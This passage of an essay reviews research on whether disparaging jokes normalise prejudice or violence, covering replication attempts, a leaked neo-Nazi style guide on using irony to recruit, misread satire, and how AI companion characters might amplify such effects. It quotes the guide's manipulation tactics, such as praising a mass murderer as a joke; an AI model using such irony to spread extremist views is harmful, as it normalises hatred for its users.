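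The first experiment is especially useful because it included sexist statements as well as jokes. The statements were also hostile to women but didn't have the same effect, so the humour seems to have mattered. Of the experiments described here, these two come closest to measuring action, although promising a donation in a laboratory is very different from committing violence.

Later research suggests that the effect depends on the target. In *The effect of disparagement humor on the acceptability of prejudice*, Mendiburo-Seguel and Ford (2019) studied residents of Santiago, Chile, who saw prejudice against politicians as completely acceptable and prejudice against gay men as between acceptable and unacceptable. After reading jokes that demeaned gay men, participants considered prejudice against gay men more acceptable. Jokes about politicians had no comparable effect, presumably because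 participants already considered prejudice against politicians acceptable. McLatchie and Thomae cite a similar contrast between Muslims and terrorists.

On this account, a joke about lazy town-hall clerks would do little, since people already complain about officials openly. Most people, however, condemn violence against officials. If the theory extends to violence, a joke about burning down the town hall should have little effect while that condemnation is firm, and more effect once part of the public starts to excuse such attacks. This is an extrapolation, because these experiments were about prejudice and discrimination.

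### Attempts to repeat the results

Thomae and Viki reported in 2013 that sexist jokes made men high in hostile sexism more willing to say that they would commit rape in an imagined situation. Ten years later, McLatchie and Thomae tried twice to reproduce the effect, registering their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

A total of 530 men took part in two attempts, the first using the original jokes and the second using newer ones. Each man read five jokes, either four sexist and one neutral or four neutral and one sexist. He then read five scenarios of date rape and said whether he would have behaved as the man in the scenario did. Hostile sexism predicted the men's answers in both attempts, but the sexist jokes didn't strengthen that link. In the first attempt, the link was slightly weaker after the sexist jokes.

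McLatchie and Thomae summarised the evidence with a Bayes factor:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if the effect exists / probability of the data if it does not

The Bayes factor for the original study and the two replications together was 0.04, where 1 would favour neither side. This means the results are about 25 times more probable if sexist jokes don't have this effect on hostile men than if they do. The figure depends on the assumed size of the effect, but the conclusion held over a wide range of assumptions.

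The replications had flaws of their own. The researchers recruited participants online and didn't check whether they were paying attention, although excluding those who wrote nonsense when invited to add a joke hardly changed the result. The men also found the supposedly neutral jokes fairly sexist. In the first replication, they rated the mostly neutral set 3.63 out of 7 for sexism and the mostly sexist set 5.05, a weaker contrast than in the original study. Still, the original had only 107 participants, and small studies tend to overstate effects when journals publish mainly positive results.

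Weber, Klingelhoefer and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing sexism in comedy under the lens of social identity threat*, tested whether comedy changes attitudes. They showed 384 people one of two clips, each just over a minute long, from a show by Anthony Jeselnik, an American comedian known for offensive material. The first clip included rape jokes. The second was about babies on planes and included a joke about the September 11 attacks, so both were dark but only the first was sexist. Afterwards, the two groups did not differ in benevolent sexism, the belief that women are delicate and need men's protection.

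Weber and colleagues say that this result is not strong evidence for or against prejudiced norm theory. They measured the milder kind of sexism, and a clip full of rape jokes might be more likely to affect open hostility. The result also fits the theory as Ford and Ferguson first stated it, since they expected jokes to release existing prejudice rather than create it.

The sexist clip may have affected the women who watched it. In an imagined task, they were less interested than men in being the leader, while there was no such gap after the other clip. Measuring only the audience's hostility would not have revealed this effect. The effect was small, however, and the direct comparison between the two groups of women narrowly missed statistical significance.

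Neither team repeated the 2008 experiments involving money, so those results still stand, but the rape study no longer seems to support them. The evidence is strongest for the first two of the four effects, that people notice less hostility in a joke and find it more acceptable. There is much less reason to think that a few jokes change attitudes or make anyone violent.

### Irony as a recruiting method

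Some extremists nevertheless use jokes to win people over. A 17-page style guide for writers at the neo-Nazi website *The Daily Stormer* leaked in 2017, and *Welcome to the Dark Side* (Sinokki, 2025) analyses it in detail. The guide's author admits that the irony is a ploy, compares humour to "adding cherry flavour to children's medicine", and tells writers that outsiders "should not be able to tell if we are joking or not".

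The guide tells writers to always refer to Anders Breivik, who murdered 77 people in Norway in 2011, as a heroic freedom fighter. It says that readers will assume this is a joke, but that part of their brain will not. The line resembles the goose's toast to a real arsonist, except that the guide's praise is meant to sink in while readers take it for a joke.

The philosopher Sinokki suggests why this might work. Following the writer Arthur Koestler, he holds that to get a joke, a listener has to combine two ways of seeing a situation that don't normally fit together. In an extremist joke, one of these is the ideology, including its view of which groups are contemptible. A reader who works out why the joke is meant to be funny has learned to see the world, for a moment, as an extremist does, which makes the next joke easier to get. Because the site's jokes are mostly about the news, the reader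 also practices applying the ideology to real events.

Sinokki doesn't claim that getting the joke means accepting the ideology. An anti-racist can understand a racist joke and refuse to find it funny. He thinks people often play along out of loneliness or grievance, since laughing together offers them a place in a group. He also thinks the method works mainly for ideologies that divide people into good and bad, because a joke can convey that division quickly.

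There are two psychological accounts of why an amused reader might be less critical. According to one, people treat a joke as unimportant and don't bother to examine its message. According to the other, working out a joke uses up mental effort they would need to argue back. If the first is right, telling readers that the writer is serious should help. If the second is right, they may need only a little more time.

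Sinokki's argument is weakest where it moves from being able to use a way of seeing to adopting it. Heck's objection to the argument about pornography applies here too, because people can accept an assumption for the length of a joke and then drop it. *A Modest Proposal* also requires its readers to think of poor children as livestock, and Swift expected this to disgust them. Using someone's way of seeing can evidently turn a reader against that person as well as towards them. Sinokki relies on repetition and the desire to belong to explain why some readers adopt it instead. This is plausible, but his paper is theoretical and has no data on readers, and the style guide is evidence only of what its author wanted.

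In *Unmasking the Dark Side of Humour*, Schmid, Schulze and Drexel examined 1,200 memes posted in German-language far-right channels on the messaging app Telegram in 2020 and 2021. Memes that combined an openly far-right message with humour got more views than memes with only one of the two. Aggressive humour or satire on its own was associated with fewer views. The viewers were mostly people already in far-right channels, and view counts don't show whether they were persuaded, amused or appalled.

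*Funny Weapons* (Bayarri Toscano and Fernández-Villanueva, 2025) examines violence in memes from recent presidential campaigns in Brazil, El Salvador and Argentina. It concludes that far-right memes used humour to present violence against political opponents as trivial or legitimate. The researchers combined their analysis of the memes with fieldwork during the campaigns, but they did not test experimentally whether the memes made anyone more tolerant of violence.

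### Taking satire at face value

The *Daily Stormer* presents sincere views as irony, but audiences can also mistake irony for sincerity. From 2005 to 2014, the American comedian Stephen Colbert played a pompous conservative television host of the same name on *The Colbert Report*. *The Irony of Satire* (LaMarre, Landreville and Beam, 2009) studied how 332 people understood him. According to Columbia Journalism Review, they were college students who watched clips from the show.

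In one study, liberals and conservatives found Colbert equally funny. According to the study's summary, quoted in Mother Jones' *Conservatives Think Colbert Is Serious*, conservatives were more likely to think that he was only pretending to joke and meant what he said, while liberals were more likely to see satire. Each side tended to believe that he agreed with them. Columbia Journalism Review notes that a study 35 years earlier had found much the same among viewers of the sitcom *All in the Family*, whose main character is a bigot.

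This finding concerns whether the audience thinks a speaker is joking at all, which is an earlier question than the four effects quite cover. It also makes laughter less reliable as evidence. The US Supreme Court relied partly on listeners' laughter in *Watts*, but Colbert's conservative viewers laughed too, and many of them thought he was serious.

Colbert is the closest example in this research to an AI character, because he played a named persona whose opinions differed from his own. A viewer who wondered what he really thought could look for an interview. Someone talking to an extremist AI character may have no way to find out whether its designer meant to ridicule extremists, and users who share the character's views have the least reason to ask.

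### From an audience to a conversation

The experiments described here gave people finished material, such as a caption, a list of jokes or a short clip. None used a chatbot that could reply. With AI characters, conversation, repetition and attachment could each plausibly strengthen or weaken the effects.

Other people's reactions influence how a listener takes a joke. In *That's not funny*, Thomas, McGarty and colleagues (2020) ran three experiments, with 95, 213 and 220 participants, on an imitation video-sharing site and social network. Thomas explains for SPSP, a society of social psychologists, that everyone saw the same clip, which included a joke based on stereotypes of gay people, but with different comments under it. Participants who saw angry comments were more likely to object to the joke. Amused comments did not similarly affect whether people objected, at least in the first experiment.

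In a private chat, the user is alone with the character that made the joke, and the character will probably make another. There are no bystanders to get angry, which removes one of the things that might lead the user to object.

Privacy also removes part of the mechanism in prejudiced norm theory, which is about people who hide their prejudice for fear of what others will think. A user alone with an app has less of this fear, so a joke has less restraint to release. The user also may not conclude from a cartoon goose's jokes that their colleagues tolerate prejudice. If the theory is right, a character should have more influence when users think it represents other people, for instance because thousands of people share its lines.

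Users also take an active part in a conversation. Someone who supplies the next line of a running joke about burning officials has to think in the joke's terms, and on Sinokki's account this should be better practice than reading a meme. But a user can also ask the goose whether it is serious, which isn't possible with a meme. The answer would help only if the character stopped joking to give it.

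The largest difference in scale between these studies and conversations with AI characters is repetition. Participants in Munich saw one hostile post for 20 seconds and those in Weber's study saw a single clip, but people may talk to a character every day for months. A 21-year-old in Schmid's interviews, a keen user of memes, said of himself and others like him, "Desensitization is kind of going on." The *Daily Stormer* guide tells writers to repeat the same points and keep them fresh by applying them to current events. A language model could do that without any effort from its designer.

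Weber and colleagues raise the possibility of a spiral in which people with sexist attitudes find sexist comedy funnier, watch more of it and become more sexist. In their data, people who scored higher on benevolent sexism found the sexist clip slightly funnier (a correlation of 0.20), but only a long-term study could show whether the other steps follow. The spiral could be faster with a chatbot, because a user who laughs at a cruel joke may get another in the next message.

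Repetition could just as easily make a joke less funny. If the goose's enthusiasm for arson is funny because it is surprising, the fiftieth proposal will amuse hardly anyone, and the user may come to treat it as a verbal tic. But a user who no longer notices that the goose is recommending arson may also fail to notice when it starts recommending burning down a real building.

Attachment might matter most for companion characters. In Weber's experiment, the more people liked Jeselnik, the less inappropriate they found his jokes (a strong correlation of −0.65). However, the researchers asked about liking after the clip, so people may have liked him because they enjoyed the jokes. Accounting for liking also did not change the results on sexism. The correlation is a reason to expect that users will judge a favourite character's jokes leniently, but it does not show that they will adopt its views.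 Someone as attached to a companion as Chail was to Sarai might react differently from a person who has watched a minute of stand-up. A cruel joke from a normally gentle companion could also shock a user more than the same joke from Bad Rudi.

The joker's apparent identity may matter too. A French woman in Schmid's interviews said that a meme about terrorists in France would bother her less if it came from her French cousin than from a German neighbour. McLatchie and Thomae mention a 2017 study in which sexist jokes increased men's stated willingness to commit rape more when a woman told them. That study is weak support because it used the same kind of measure that later failed to replicate. But if people do tolerate more from someone in the group a joke demeans, a designer can make them more tolerant of any character's jokes by adding a few words about its background to the system prompt.
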